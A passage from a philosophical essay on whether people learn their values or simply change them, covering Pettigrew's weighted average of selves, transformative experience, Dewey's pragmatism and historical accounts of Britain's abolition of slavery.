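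Schwarz's *Desire Reflection* gives a counterexample even to this. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning without a ticket. Later she learns whether she has won, but by then she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she has won or lost, she will hope that she didn't spend the dollar. She can therefore be certain in advance that she will later hope she didn't buy a ticket, although she should obviously buy one.

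The average is wrong because buying a ticket affects what Mary is likely to learn. When she is confident that she will buy one, she thinks there is a 50% chance she will hear that she has won. If she does, not having bought a ticket will seem worth $1,000 to her. But if she did not buy one, she would almost certainly not win.

Schwarz solves this by making the rule conditional, as van Fraassen's original principle was. On the supposition that she will later value an option at x, an agent should value it at x now. If Mary doesn't buy a ticket and later values not having bought one at $1,000, then she must have won without a ticket, which is worth $1,000 to her now as well. The simple average still works for Effie and the friend, because enlisting or eating fish would not affect what they learn about value.

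A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out another limit to the principle. Suppose a runner faces high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow. Tomorrow she will rightly believe that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but she shouldn't believe it today. Schwarz agreed that the principle does not apply to claims that might become true or false in the meantime. "Family life is what matters most for me" could be such a claim. If it is false of a woman at 25 and true of her at 40, she can foresee that she will come to believe it without being irrational at either age. But then what is valuable for her has changed, not just her beliefs about it.

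### When facts and values are linked

Pettigrew proved that what holds for Effie holds for everyone who satisfies the reflection principle and an independence condition. Under the independence condition, supposing that a particular utility function is correct does not change a person's credences about the state of the world. The person can then work out their credences about facts and values separately and multiply them, as in the 0.8 × 0.5 used to calculate the friend's first score.

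Learning can break this independence. Suppose that the friend, instead of reading the book, asks a fully reliable adviser, who will tell her only whether her dinner involves suffering that counts. Her present credence that it does is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The dinner is worth −3 if the adviser says yes and 2 if the adviser says no, so the average is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0, which matches her present score.

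But if she keeps treating facts and values separately, she gets the wrong answer. After a "no", her credence that fish suffer falls to 2/3 and her credence that animal suffering counts falls to 1/6. Multiplying these gives a 1/9 chance that both are true, though she now knows they are not. She would value the dinner at about 1.44 instead of 2, and the average of her later scores would be about −0.33.

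She can avoid this by holding credences in combinations of facts and values, such as "fish suffer and their suffering counts". The value of an act is then:

value of an act = the sum, over all combinations, of P(the combination) × the utility of the act in that combination

Pettigrew uses this joint form later in the chapter. The reflection principle applies directly to each combination of facts and values, so the average later value equals the present value whether or not facts and values are independent.

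### Does the utility function change after all?

The joint form also leads to the first main difficulty. These are the utilities the friend uses for a fish dinner:

| | Animal suffering counts | Animal suffering does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Fish suffer | −3 | 2 |
| Fish do not suffer | 2 | 2 |

These four numbers stay the same whatever she reads. If we treat "animal suffering counts" as one more fact about the world, she maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, with a constant utility function over a larger set of possibilities. The same is true of Effie and of the shopper choosing fruit. Houlding accepts that adaptive utility is also constant if we treat it as a function of both a person's decisions and her beliefs about her state of mind.

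A defender of constant goals could therefore accept all of the mathematics, but the two views differ about what stays constant. Stigler and Becker think it is a liking for particular things, such as music appreciation, while the objectivist thinks it is closer to a wish for whatever is really valuable. By itself, that wish predicts as little about Aneri as "getting what she endorses" did.

The larger function also gives the same value to diners who differ in a practical way. Eating fish is worth 0 both to a diner with p = 0.4 and q = 1 and to one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5. Research on fish would be a good way to persuade the first diner to stop, while the second is more likely to need an argument about ethics.

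Such an agent also cannot come to accept a utility function that she has completely ruled out, because conditioning never raises a credence from 0. If she runs out of evidence about value while q is 0.5, she will behave from then on exactly like someone who is certain that fish suffering counts for −2.5.

### Comparing utility functions on one scale

All of these averages require the candidate functions to share a scale, but the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the function on which animal suffering counts by 10. It now gives the dinner −30 if fish suffer and 20 if they don't, but it still ranks every option and every lottery the same way. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the expected utility of eating drops from 0 to −9. If we divide the original function by 10 instead, the expected utility is 0.9. The friend's credences and each function's rankings are the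 same in all three cases, yet she is indifferent in the first, abstains in the second and eats in the third.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier dealt with this by assuming that every candidate utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. He could then give those two outcomes the same utilities in all of them. As Houlding points out, this assumption is often unreasonable, because a person might like apples best in one state of mind and bananas best in another.

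Houlding's alternative uses lotteries over pairs of an outcome and a state of mind. He describes a patient who is unsure how much she cares about recovering quickly. She gives a utility of 1 to the best recovery if speed is what matters most to her, and 0 to the worst recovery in the same state of mind. She might then judge that the best recovery, if speed is only fairly important to her, is as good as a 0.7 chance of the first pair and a 0.3 chance of the second. A similar judgement about the worst recovery completes the scale. Nobody could offer her these lotteries, because nobody can choose which state of mind she is in. Houlding also admits that if she had to compare every outcome this way, she would need to know her preferences already, which would defeat much of the purpose of adaptive utility.

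The problem may be worse for whole moral theories. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) presents impossibility results according to which, on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, the average value of an act across theories is undefined. The friend can still calculate an average because both her candidates assign 2 to a harmless fish dinner and 0 to going without. If she treats these as the same amounts on both, they fix the scale. A person torn between two religions might have no such shared values to fix it.

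Pettigrew rejects the One True Utility Solution partly because it requires so much precision. Most people would agree that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. But the solution also requires an objective fact about whether a life spent among books is better than one spent in nature, and by exactly how much. Pettigrew finds it extremely implausible that such a fact exists.

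Pettigrew also describes what follows if values have no such truth to aim at. Suppose one person has to decide for a group whose members share the same utilities but have different beliefs. If she hears everyone's beliefs and then acts on her own revised ones, the others might think she is mistaken, but they can't call her unfair, because they were all trying to get at the same truth. They can call her unfair if the members' values differ and she acts on her own values. He thinks a person who decides by her present values alone may be similarly unfair to her past and future selves.

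### How facts become evidence about value

The second main difficulty concerns the credences that link facts to values. The book raised the friend's q because she thought she was three times as likely to find it convincing if animal suffering counts. A reader who thought she was equally likely to find it convincing either way would finish it with q still at 0.5. Another might think that books like this are most persuasive when their conclusions are false, and so lower q after finding it convincing. All three could agree about every ordinary fact, including what the book says and how they felt as they read it. They differ only in a credence that connects those facts to value, and the facts don't determine that credence. One of them could revise it after a further observation, but she would need another such credence to interpret that observation, so Hume's gap remains in the prior credences.

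An objectivist can reply that ordinary learning has the same problem, since no observation proves that thermometers work to someone who starts out certain that they don't. That is fair, but people can check a thermometer against other thermometers and against whether water freezes, so people who disagree about it tend to come to agree, provided that none of them started out certain. It is hard to think of a similar check for q, because the friend could eat fish for the rest of her life and never observe whether their suffering mattered.

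The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have suggested that people already treat felt reward as evidence about their own values, and learn from it as they do from other evidence. In their example, a man tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then he hears that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted, so he lowers his opinion of them. Later he reflects that he would feel disgust at putting any insect in his mouth, whatever he valued. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about his values, and he partly restores his first opinion. He reasons like someone who sees a wet pavement, learns that a sprinkler was on, and becomes less confident that it rained.

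In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell propose that the rewards a person receives are evidence of her values. Her values are whatever consistent valuation best summarises those rewards, much as the idea of one boy called Harry Potter summarises the contents of many books and films. They accept that people's rewards might turn out to have no such pattern. They also give a way to tell learning about values from a change in them. A man who thinks he values power may find that he is squeamish about stepping on people to get it. If he would have felt the same at any earlier time, he has learned something about values he already had. But ageing and pregnancy alter the rewards themselves, and they count these as real changes in values.

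The main objection is that reward might create values instead of revealing them. One commenter on the post imagined a young child whose friends prize hard work and who comes to feel good about dutiful work. If the child's parents had encouraged puzzles, the same child might have come to feel good about solving them instead. It is hard to say which of these values the child was discovering. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, argues that desires, preferences and values are all built out of valence, roughly how good or bad a thought feels. If so, an experience that makes a thought feel better changes what the person values, and there may have been no earlier fact to discover.

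People who agree about the rewards can also disagree about which ones to trust. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as a faulty signal, like a television screen that suddenly turns blue. A commenter replied that some users simply say they like the drug. The rush can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the rush is evidence of the user's values.

Wentworth and Lorell's test still works in simpler cases. If a woman enjoys her first cup of coffee at 30, and would have enjoyed it just as much at 20, she has discovered something about her tastes. If instead she disliked coffee at 20, and disliked her first fifty cups at 30, but now looks forward to it every morning, her tastes have changed.

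## The view that some goals change without any learning

A woman who disliked her first fifty cups of coffee and then came to look forward to coffee every morning changed her taste without correcting an error. Some philosophers think people's goals can change in the same way, even in the things that matter most to them, such as work, family and politics.

### Experiences that teach and experiences that change people

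In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguished two effects an experience can have. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, when she could not have learned it any other way. For example, nobody knows the taste of durian, a pungent tropical fruit, until they try it. A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences, which eating durian rarely does.

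Paul thinks that becoming a parent usually teaches a woman what it is like to have a child of her own and also changes what she cares about, which may include how much she cares about her career. Pettigrew has seen his friends' priorities change in this way. After having children, they liked their old friends as much as before, but they came to rank time with their child above time with friends.

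The two effects raise different problems for expected utility theory. Paul argues that a woman who doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her cannot assign it a utility, and that statistics about other parents are too coarse to help. Pettigrew replies that she can treat her future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli illustrate his reply with made-up figures in *Preference Change* (2023). If 40% of parents like her value having children at 2 and the other 60% value it at 4, she can give it a value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

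This deals with her ignorance, but 3.2 is the average value parenthood would have for her once she was a parent. Suppose she values it at only 1 today, on the same scale. She still has to decide whether to use 1, 3.2 or something in between, and she can't settle that by learning more about parents.

### Do fundamental preferences change?

Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if it is not based on the person's other preferences and beliefs. They argue, against Stigler and Becker, that fundamental preferences sometimes change. If preferences are states of the brain, things that alter the brain can alter preferences. Heroin and brain damage are obvious candidates, but growing up and pregnancy also change the body in ways that could affect what a person wants. Anyone who thinks that preferences stay constant has to explain why none of these things changes them.

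The heroin case is not decisive, because the reduced capacity for euphoria that Stigler and Becker proposed is also a change in the brain. But Strohmaier and Messerli add that keeping preferences constant requires extra assumptions. Stigler and Becker had to assume a hidden commodity, "euphoria", and a particular kind of demand for it. In other cases, the assumptions needed may be more complicated than a change of preference, and no better supported.

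New information can also change a preference without giving the person a reason to change it. In one of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, an outgoing person loses interest in social events after learning from a letter that someone he loved has died. The news changes him roughly as an illness might, without showing that social events are less enjoyable or worthwhile than he thought.

Their other example involves two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who both prefer medicine to physics by the same amount. Both see a patient die. They already knew that patients die, and had a good idea of how it would feel. Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays in medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that preferences differ in robustness, which they call "commitment", as well as in strength. They propose that an experience changes a preference only if its intensity exceeds the commitment to that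 preference. If the death has an intensity of 7, it will overcome Doyle's commitment of 6 but not Paris's commitment of 8.

They accept that the model needs empirical testing and that it would be hard to measure an experience's intensity independently of its effects. Without such a measurement, the numbers are only another way of recording that Doyle switched and Paris did not. Someone who thinks values are learned could instead say that the two students had different credences about what such a death would show about the value of a medical career.

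### Dietrich and List's model of changing reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List give a more detailed account of how a preference can change without new information. In their model, every option has certain properties, but only some of these motivate a person at any given time. The person has a "weighing relation", which ranks every possible set of properties. Between two options, she chooses the one whose set of currently motivating properties ranks higher.

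Strohmaier and Messerli apply the model to Paris's choice of course. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics, physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation ranks having both properties first, followed by a great professor alone, mathematics alone, and neither.

| What motivates Paris | How she ranks the courses |
|---|---|
| The professor and the mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
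| Only the professor | Medicine first, physics and biology equal |
| Only the mathematics | Physics first, medicine and biology equal |
| Neither | All three equal |

Paris could therefore switch from medicine to physics because she stopped caring who taught her. She would not have learned anything about either course, and she need not have been wrong to care about the professor before.

Dietrich and List hold the weighing relation constant, which limits the changes they can explain. If Paris's relation ranked every set containing mathematics below having no properties, no change in what motivates her could make her prefer physics to medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli see no reason why a person who hated mathematics could not become an enthusiast. They also point out that the weighing relation closely resembles a preference, so the changes in the table are not fundamental. A defender of constant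 goals could accept the whole model and say that Paris's deepest preferences stayed the same while different ones became active.

### Which utility function should a person use?

If fundamental preferences do change, expected utility theory is missing an instruction. It tells a person to maximise expected utility, but not which utility function to use when her choice will affect a time at which she has a different one. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks that the answer is easy, and that she should use her present utilities. Three cases in Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) suggest that it is not so simple:

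- **A water park.** You love Disney's water parks and could pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one. You know that you won't enjoy water parks in 20 years. Pettigrew thinks you should keep your money, so your future utilities decide.
- **Immigration.** You have liberal views on immigration and expect them to become illiberal. You can choose now the policy that your country will adopt in 20 years. Pettigrew thinks you should choose a liberal one, because you regard your future view as wrong.
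- **A friendship.** You can accept your dream job abroad, starting in 20 years, but taking it would end a new friendship. You now prefer the job, but by then you will prefer the friendship. Pettigrew thinks that both sets of values matter here, and that it also matters how long you will hold each of them.

*The Desire Machine*, a paper on well-being, describes what goes wrong with using only the old desires or only the new ones to judge a change in desires. Someone who wants a thing tends to help bring it about. If she stops wanting it, it becomes less likely, so the change looks bad by her present desires. By that standard, almost every change would be a mistake, including giving up the desires of childhood.

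Judging a change by the new desires has the opposite fault. That standard makes it better to want to take up woodworking than to want to go to Mars, since woodworking is easier, and better still to want only what is already happening. *The Desire Machine* imagines a device that achieves this through minor brain surgery. Its users want everything that happens, including every injustice, so they are never frustrated and never try to change anything. Most people would not think the surgery had done the users good.

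Some philosophers try to rule out the machine by requiring coherence. They say a person should not have conflicting desires, should want the means to her ends, and should not have desires that she wishes she didn't have. A change of desire is rational if it makes the whole set more coherent. The machine fails this test because its users' new desires do not grow out of their old ones. But an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones she had at five, and she is not irrational for having changed. Coherence is also too easy to achieve, since Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.

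*The Desire Machine* proposes instead that desires can be more or less fitting, as beliefs can be true or false. Satisfying a desire adds more to a person's well-being the more desirable its object is. What is desirable can depend on who desires it, since dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. This rules out the machine, because injustice is not fitting to want. However, it also brings back a standard outside the person's own desires, and someone unsure what that standard required would have value uncertainty. The proposal may not help Aneri much either, if conformity and self-direction are both fitting for a police recruit to value.

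### Ullmann-Margalit and second-order preferences

Another approach is to rely on second-order preferences, which are a person's preferences about her own preferences. In 2006, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed this for big decisions. Under her proposal, a woman choosing between travelling and having a child should ask whether she would rather be someone who wants to travel or someone who wants a child.

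Pettigrew thinks this works in some cases. His character Giang values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but wishes he cared about frivolity a little more. Giang's friend Gail has the balance he would like, and he is sure that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will become more like hers. An evening of joking with Gail is a waste of time according to his present first-order preferences, but he should go according to his second-order preferences.

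Pettigrew's first objection is that second-order preferences can change too. A woman might prefer to be childless and be glad that she does, but if she had a child, she would prefer being a parent and be glad of that instead. Her present and later second-order preferences would then conflict, just as her first-order ones do. She could ask which second-order preferences she would rather have, but those third-order preferences might change as well.

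Pettigrew also doubts that second-order preferences have any special authority. When Giang notices that his preferences conflict, he could try to become less serious, but he could equally decide that wanting to be more frivolous was a mistake. Pettigrew compares this to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. She has to give up something, but she can't work out what from the conflict alone.

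A supporter of Ullmann-Margalit might reply that second-order preferences reflect the life a person finds meaningful. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that someone who has always wanted to want children might have a child and find that the duties of a parent mean little to her. In that case, her second-order preference was a poor guide to what she would find meaningful.

### Pettigrew's weighted average of selves

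Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group. People already combine the views of different members of a group when they count votes or pool the estimates of several climate scientists. He combines the utilities of the different selves by taking a weighted average:

utility used for the decision = the sum, over all times, of the weight given to the self at that time × that self's utility for the outcome

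The weights add up to 1. He averages only the utilities, and takes the probabilities from the person's present credences.

He supposes that police work is worth 3 by Aneri's present values and 10 by the values she would have as an officer. The conservation job is worth 5 both now and later, because it would leave her values unchanged. If her past selves get no weight, her present self gets weight w, and her future self gets the rest, police work is worth 3w + 10(1 − w). This equals 5 when w = 5/7, or about 0.71.

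| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Police work | Conservation job | Aneri's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 5/7 | 2/7 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |

The jobs and her values at each time are the same in every row. Someone who gives her present self a weight of 1 will be very reluctant to change, while someone who gives it a weight of 0 will accept any change that leaves her satisfied afterwards.

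Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights, but he suggests what to consider in choosing them. Drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, he proposes giving more weight to selves with whom one shares more memories, beliefs and values. If police training would make Aneri almost unrecognisable to herself, she could give the future officer less weight. He also thinks past selves can count, for example if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. The philosopher Richard Brandt had found it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years earlier.

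Pettigrew points out that if every self gets the same weight, which might seem fairest, a person could raise her average just by learning to value whatever situation she was in. People in an authoritarian society would then have a reason to come to like it, if they could. This is a milder form of the problem with the desire machine.

Paul had made a similar complaint about the theory in Pettigrew's 2014 post. That theory used only a person's present view on matters of objective value, such as immigration policy, but it added up her other utilities across her present and future selves without giving the present one priority. Paul described a woman who is happily child-free but would come to prefer parenthood if she had a child. Pettigrew replied that if the woman's values would simply reverse, the theory would rank the two lives equally. If she would value parenthood twice as much as she now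 values being childless, she should have the child according to the theory, which seemed right to him. Paul objected that the woman would have to replace herself with someone she does not want to become, and that a theory requiring this leaves out much of what people care about in such choices.

Under Pettigrew's theory, the woman can choose to stay childless if she gives her present self enough weight. But letting her choose the weights makes the theory less useful as advice. Two women with the same present values and expectations could make opposite choices, and both might be rational under the theory. It includes some considerations for deciding how much weight they ought to give their future selves, but it doesn't specify a number.

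The calculation also requires a common scale for different selves, just as a calculation under value uncertainty requires one for different utility functions. Suppose Aneri has overestimated how strongly she would feel as an officer, and the 10 should have been a 6 on her present scale. Police work would then be worth 3w + 6(1 − w), and she should choose it only if w is below 1/3. With equal weights on her present and future selves, she would now choose the conservation job.

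### Could the new parent have learned something?

Someone who thinks that values are learned will believe new parents who say that a baby taught them the importance of family. On this view, the parents used to underestimate it, and there is no need to balance their old values against their new ones, because the old ones were less well informed.

Parents learn some things, such as how tired they will be and how it feels when a child smiles at them. The dispute is whether the rest of the change in their goals is learning too. A few tests can help, though none works in every case.

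One test of whether the parent learned something is whether she could have predicted the change. By the reflection principle, a person who expects to learn by conditioning should already hold the average of her possible later views. The woman who values parenthood at 1 expects to value it at 3.2, on average, if she has a child. If she would be learning about its value, she should raise her estimate to 3.2 today. If she sees no reason to do so because she thinks having a child simply makes people feel that way, she is not treating the change as learning.

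This test can provide evidence against learning, but it can't show that learning occurred. Effie's possible later views of the army averaged out to her present view, but they would also do so if her feelings at 30 depended on a coin toss.

Another useful question is whether the person would have become just as convinced if the truth had been different. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and she will have a different child without that risk. She now thinks waiting would be much better. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she would not exchange it for any other.

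She would presumably become just as attached to the child she would have had by waiting. Her attachment to either child is therefore not evidence that having that child was the better choice, and she should wait even though she would later be glad if she didn't. She might still learn something more general from either child, such as how much she can love someone.

A third test is whether the new value lasts when its cause is gone. While Chinara is writing a novel, she will badly want to have written it, and she will stop caring once she has finished. She will not have forgotten anything or found a flaw in her earlier reasons, so it is hard to describe either the start or the end of her desire as learning. If a parent's devotion rose and fell with her hormones while her memories and beliefs stayed the same, the hormones would explain it better than learning would. But a value that lasts does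 not necessarily come from learning, since habits can also last for decades.

If the parent has learned that family matters more than travel, she should also think that her childless friends who put travel first are making the mistake she used to make. If her goals have only changed, she can think that her friends are right about their own lives and that she was right about hers before the baby was born. She might also say that family matters more than travel for her now, and that it didn't before. Then she has learned something true about her values, but it became true only when they changed.

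## The view that principles are tested by living under them

Whether a new parent has learned that family matters or has simply changed, she now has to live by her new priorities. She may cut her working hours, and a few years later be glad she did, or be bored and short of money. American pragmatist philosophers think results like these are evidence about the priorities themselves. They treat a goal or moral principle as a hypothesis that people test by acting on it.

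Evidence can therefore count against a final goal as well as against a choice of means. This resembles value uncertainty, except that there is no correct utility function to find. John Dewey (1859–1952), the pragmatist whose work on ethics is best known, thought value judgements could be true or false in a practical sense. As Welchman explains in *Dewey's moral philosophy* (2010), Dewey did not think this required a special class of moral facts.

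### Dewey on ends and means

Dewey distinguished valuing something from evaluating it. A baby who likes milk and reaches for it is valuing it. Evaluation begins when someone asks whether a thing is worth wanting, usually because acting on the want has caused trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream out of habit until she notices that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. She thinks through the consequences of each, decides the pills would be a nuisance, and comes to want the lactose-free kind.

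On Dewey's account, her judgement that lactose-free ice cream is better means that if she eats it, certain consequences will follow and she will value them. She can test both parts by eating some. If her stomach is fine but the ice cream tastes of chalk, the judgement was wrong and she should revise it.

Stigler and Becker could accept all of this, since the woman presumably wanted a pleasant dessert and no stomach ache from the start. But Dewey also denied that people can settle on their ends first and look for the means afterwards. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners scorch their fingers touching the pigs, lick their fingers and discover that they like the taste. After that, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, put pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey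 argued that this is absurd only if the value of an end depends on what it takes to get it.

Expected utility theory can handle the burning house, because the outcome includes the loss of the house as well as the pork. But the theory assumes that the owners already have a utility for that whole outcome. Dewey thought that people often find out how they value an outcome only by getting it, along with everything that comes with it. Suppose a lawyer wants partnership in her firm for its own sake. She becomes a partner after ten years of long days, which also leave her with few friends and little interest in anything except work. She now knows what being a partner involves, and may reasonably conclude that it was not worth wanting.

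### Millgram on learning what matters

In *Practical Induction* (1997), the philosopher Elijah Millgram gave a more specific account of how people learn such things. He argued against instrumentalism, the view that all reasoning about what to do consists of finding means to ends one already has. He thought people also reason about what to do by induction, generalizing from experience as they do about facts. For example, someone who has enjoyed several long walks alone might conclude that solitude is worth having, and start to look for it elsewhere.

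Millgram's main argument concerns unfamiliar situations. A person who could only work out how to achieve her existing goals would be poorly prepared for a foreign country or for retirement, because she formed those goals without knowing what either would be like. She needs a way to learn what matters there, and Millgram thinks pleasure and displeasure provide one.

An instrumentalist can answer that the walker wanted pleasure all along and learned that solitude produces it. For Millgram, though, pleasure is a sign that something is worth wanting, and the walker isn't pursuing the sign, just as a person who checks a thermometer isn't pursuing a reading. His view has the same weakness as Wentworth and Lorell's account of reward. The walker may have acquired a taste for solitude from the pleasant walks without learning anything about its value.

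### Deutsch on goals as conjectures

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that people guess at theories and keep the guesses that survive criticism, rather than deriving theories from observations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch applied this to morality as well as science. In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, the AI safety researcher Eli Tyre summarises the "critical rationalist" view that a person's goals are ideas like any others, and that people tend to improve them through criticism. On this view, inborn tendencies matter at the start but need not last. For example, a person with a natural fear of heights can learn to find skydiving exhilarating.

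This differs from Bayesian learning. Conditioning shifts credence among hypotheses the agent has already thought of, whereas Deutsch is mainly interested in how people come up with new ones. He also denies that credences measure what is good about a theory. In 2014 he argued that the claim that nuclear fusion powers the sun explains why the sun shines, but its negation explains nothing. Credences in the two claims must add up to 1, but the negation does not gain whatever explanatory merit the original claim lacks.

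Goals are similar in this respect. A person can live by "liberty matters most", but "it is false that liberty matters most" gives them nothing to aim at. A Bayesian can fairly reply that credence is only meant to measure how likely a claim is to be true, but this leaves Bayesians without a rule for what to do when someone proposes a goal they had not considered.

### How Britain abolished slavery

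Pragmatists have also applied their view to whole societies, and have studied the end of slavery most closely. European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, 10–15% of those taken aboard died on the voyage, and at least as many died within a year of arriving. Wyman-McCarthy notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the trade at all saw it as an unchangeable part of how the world worked.

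In 1787, a small group of campaigners in London founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. They published eyewitness testimony, held public meetings and organised petitions, and their supporters stopped buying slave-grown sugar. The House of Commons passed a measure against the trade in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked it, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. Slavery continued in the colonies. In the last days of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled. In 1833, after 1.5 million people in Britain had signed petitions for emancipation, Parliament passed an act to free about 800,000 slaves.

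A historian writing in The New York Review of Books reports that research since the 1970s has completely undermined the argument that Britain gave up slavery for economic reasons. The historian Eric Williams made that argument in 1944, claiming that the British colonies in the Caribbean had been in decline since American independence. If slavery had stopped being profitable, abolition would not have required anyone's goals to change. But the British slave system was still expanding at the start of the nineteenth century. Seymour Drescher, one of the researchers, called his book *Econocide* because abolishing the trade was close to economic suicide for an important part of the economy.

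### Anderson on what emancipation tested

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who works in Dewey's tradition, thinks people learned from this history that slavery was wrong. In her *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), she said she wanted to avoid begging the question by calling a change progress just because it led to what we now believe. She wanted to know whether anything about how people's beliefs changed would indicate progress, whatever we believe now.

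In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), Anderson argued that traditional moral arguments such as the Golden Rule were largely ineffective in the American debate over slavery. Defenders of slavery had an answer to most comparisons. When abolitionists objected to chains, defenders replied that the army used them too. When abolitionists objected that slaves were dependent and could not vote, defenders pointed out that the same was true of women.

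Her explanation is that power corrupts moral reasoning. People who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone have trouble telling what they want from what is right. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes one of her examples, the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who believed in universal human rights and opposed slavery but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge on their former owners, and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that the owners could teach their slaves to handle freedom responsibly, even though he knew that owners committed rape and murder.

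These were factual predictions, and emancipation tested them. The British government had similar worries. Edward Stanley, the minister who introduced its plan to Parliament, called emancipation a "mighty experiment". Most freed people first had to work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices". *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) describes the scheme in Jamaica, which was due to last four to six years, depending on a person's occupation. The government intended it to "socialize" former slaves and turn them into wage labourers.

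The prediction of mass revenge was wrong. Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed all enslaved people on 1 August 1834, and no massacre followed there or in the other colonies. By 1838 the colonies had ended apprenticeship, two years ahead of schedule for field workers.

The economic prediction seemed more accurate. Jamaica's sugar output roughly halved after emancipation, and many white observers, including abolitionists, concluded that freed people were lazy or not ready for freedom. Anderson thinks they misread the result. Freed people were growing food for themselves instead of sugar, recovering from their injuries and spending time with their families. White people had long admired men who were their own bosses, but did not recognise the same ideal when black farmers lived by it.

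A comparison between islands supports Anderson. Sugar output held up in Barbados and Antigua, where freed people could find little land of their own to farm. If slavery had left people incapable of free labour, output should have fallen there too. Jamaicans seem to have grown less sugar mainly because they could farm land of their own and preferred to.

In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson compares emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people fought over the terms of their work, and she argues that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral argument alone. She concludes that experiments in living are more likely to correct moral bias if everyone affected can help design them and interpret the results.

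### Whose views changed?

Some of the clearest changes were among people who already opposed slavery. White abolitionists had tended to see it as a matter of cruelty and to ask for pity, while Black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. Slaves who freed themselves or served as soldiers also made it harder to claim that black people were unfit for freedom. According to *The Experiment and Its Challenges* (Gabriel, 2023), West Indian economies faltered in the 1840s while former slaves were asserting their rights as workers. This forced American abolitionists to rethink what they meant by free labour and find other grounds for calling emancipation a success.

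There is less evidence that planters changed their goals. *A Most Imperfect Act of Abolition* (Auerbach, 2025) describes the first attempts to bring in indentured workers from India, which began in the 1830s. A planter who replaced slaves with indentured workers had found another way to pursue the same goal.

Anderson's main example of an individual is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became a priest and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". In her account, as summarised in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious and took part in rape, torture and killing without moral scruples. He looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the slave trade. He had seen the cruelty himself, so he can't have lacked information about it.

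Newton is an uncertain example. Tam points out that, on one contested reading of his life, his convictions had changed before the movement began. His published confession of 1788 may show only that he had become willing to speak. She also objects that the campaign against the slave trade was not the kind of inquiry Anderson recommends, because nearly everyone in it was a white Briton. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano were a small minority of its participants.

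Tam's second objection is strong for 1787 to 1807, the years she discusses. It is weaker for the later period, when the rebellion in Jamaica preceded the act of 1833 and freed people did much to determine what emancipation meant in practice.

### Appiah on honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave a rival explanation in *The Honor Code* (2010). He argued that people had long known the moral arguments against slavery, duelling in Britain and footbinding in China, but gave up these practices only when their ideas of honour changed.

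Duelling broke English law and Christian teaching, but the Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829, while he was prime minister, to defend his honour as a gentleman. In China, critics had attacked footbinding for centuries before reformers began to argue that it made the country an object of ridicule abroad. It then disappeared quickly. In one conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

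Appiah found that honour contributed to British abolition in three ways. During the American Revolution, each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery, which made slavery a question of national honour. The new industrial cities later competed to send Parliament the earliest or largest petition. And British workers came to feel that slavery dishonoured anyone who worked with their hands.

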